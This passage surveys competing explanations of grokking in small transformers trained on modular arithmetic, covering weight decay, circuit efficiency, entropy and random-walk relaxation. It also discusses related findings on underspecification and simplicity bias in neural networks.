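In *How to explain grokking*, Kozyrev (2025) proposes a related theory in which noise moves the network randomly through the solution set. Walking straight to a point 1,000 steps away takes 1,000 steps, but a random walk needs about a million (1,000²) to get that far from its start. This matches the two times in the original experiment if both phases cover similar distances. Kozyrev assumes without measurement that the general rule lies in a high-entropy part of the solution set. He also attributes the delay to an entropy barrier, which Zhang, Shang and colleagues did not find.

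Whether there is a barrier remains open. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on addition modulo primes of different sizes, with 50 seeds for each setting. The networks' internal representations changed from diffuse to organised when the training set contained about 40% of all pairs, and the change was sharper for larger primes. The largest variation between seeds also kept growing with the prime, as it would near a true phase transition. But the data weren't enough to tell whether the transition is continuous or abrupt. An abrupt transition, like boiling, would normally involve a barrier. Bi and colleagues used the same weight decay throughout, so their results don't show whether weight decay causes grokking.

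### What happens without weight decay?

The explanations imply different results for training without weight decay. If a slow drift towards small weights is the only cause of grokking, removing weight decay should leave the network at its first perfect fit. If circuit efficiency matters, something else has to favour the efficient circuit, and Varma and colleagues suggest the implicit bias of gradient descent. This is plausible because the output per unit of norm is closely related to the normalised margin, which gradient descent increases very slowly even without weight decay. If grokking is slow relaxation, networks should still generalise, possibly with large weights, and added random movement should make them do so sooner.

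Researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and often much harder to produce. Weight decay therefore can't be the only cause, and Varma and colleagues call these results the biggest limitation of their explanation. The results are consistent with both of the other possibilities, an implicit preference for efficient circuits and slow relaxation.

Experiments also rule out the simple explanation that a network needs a small weight norm to generalise. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to slow movement towards a range of weight norms where the network can generalise. As this predicts, when Zhang, Shang and colleagues fixed the norm at 30, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising was much shorter. But they also designed an optimiser, WanD, that explores the low-loss region using noise and an estimate of entropy.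 Without weight decay, it learned addition modulo 67 in about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as AdamW, with almost no delay, even though the norm rose to about 175. This result is less of a problem for the efficiency theory, because a network with a large norm can still be efficient if its outputs are large enough. WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near generalisation.

In a follow-up from the same group, *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of random movement more directly. They trained networks on x² + y modulo 67, using all the training examples in every step so that the batches added no noise. After the networks had fitted the training data, the weights almost stopped moving. The average distance the weights moved in 20 passes through the data fell from about 1 at the start of training to 0.01 after 100 passes, and to 0.0001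 by the end.

Chan and colleagues then swapped randomly chosen pairs of weights within a layer whenever the network's path became nearly straight. They rejected any swaps that raised the loss above its value at the start of training. With swaps and no weight decay, networks generalised after about 650 passes, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW with weight decay. Adding large random noise to the weights gave a similar speed-up. Networks trained without weight decay, swaps or large noise took longest to generalise.

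Swapping two weights doesn't change a layer's norm, so the swaps could not have helped by shrinking the weights directly. This favours slow relaxation over a drift towards small norms. The swaps don't rule out the efficiency theory, though, because they could still have helped Adam find an efficient circuit sooner. AdamW also produced grokking without added noise, so a random walk can't be the whole explanation. Weight decay and random movement each seem able to end the memorising phase.

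Efficiency and entropy may also favour the same solutions. Zhang, Shang and colleagues point out that a circuit that needs few weights leaves the others free to vary, which increases its volume. Ungrokking doesn't separate the two explanations either, because removing training examples leaves many more ways to memorise the rest, which increases the volume of the memorising solutions. A better test would compare an efficient circuit that has a small volume with a less efficient one that has a larger volume. All these experiments used small transformers on modular arithmetic, so the results may not apply to networks that learn many different skills at once.

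### Equal test accuracy, different behaviour

Once a network has grokked, its test accuracy is close to 100%. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared two such networks that had learned addition modulo 67, one from AdamW and the other from sampling at equilibrium. Both had a norm of 30 and a test accuracy of 100%.

They then trained both networks to memorise 500 additional examples with random labels. The new examples used separate input symbols, and the original training examples stayed in the training set. Both networks still fit the original training examples perfectly, but accuracy on the original test examples fell to about 75% for the AdamW network and about 95% for the equilibrium network. When the new examples instead followed the rule x + y modulo 37, the accuracies were about 97% and 100%.

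The equilibrium network used more independent directions in most of its weight matrices, which may have left it more capacity for new information. However, the evidence for a general advantage is weak. The experiment repeated the additional training with ten seeds but started from a single network of each kind, and the equilibrium network had a higher training loss, about 0.37 compared with 0.14. The experiment does show that two interpolators with perfect test accuracy can differ in ways that the test doesn't measure.

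Differences of this kind can arise by chance alone. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but from 0% to 66.2% on simple sentence pairs in which the subject and object trade places. Some copies always judged that the second sentence in such a pair followed from the first, as if "The doctor visited the lawyer" implied "The lawyer visited the doctor".

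D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently when deployed. The team found examples in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. More test data from the same source can't solve the problem if the models differ only on inputs that the source rarely produces.

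In other cases, every seed leads to the same failure, because training consistently produces networks that rely on the wrong feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. The researchers joined each photograph of a car or truck to a handwritten digit, always pairing cars with zeros and trucks with ones. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the trained networks relied only on the digits, which are simpler. They were almost always right on new images with the same pairing, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits.

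A preference for large margins can also select the wrong solution. Huang and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes of points arranged in rings. When the gap between the rings was wide, this preference led the networks to the correct circular boundary. When the gap was very narrow, a circle still fitted all the points but passed extremely close to many of them. The same preference then led the networks to irregular boundaries that curved around individual points to keep a larger margin elsewhere.

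Whether a solution is good thus depends on the data used to judge it, even if the training set and the solution stay the same. In the example of classifiers in the plane, the solution set was the arc from 20 to 70 degrees, and a classifier labels an input positive if it lies within 90 degrees of the classifier's direction. Suppose the teacher is at 40 degrees. For an input at 115 degrees, the correct label is positive, and 90% of the solution set agrees. For an input at 135 degrees, the correct label is negative, and only half of the solution set agrees. A random interpolator is therefore usually correct if most new inputs resemble the one at 115 degrees, but correct only about half the time if they resemble the one at 135 degrees.
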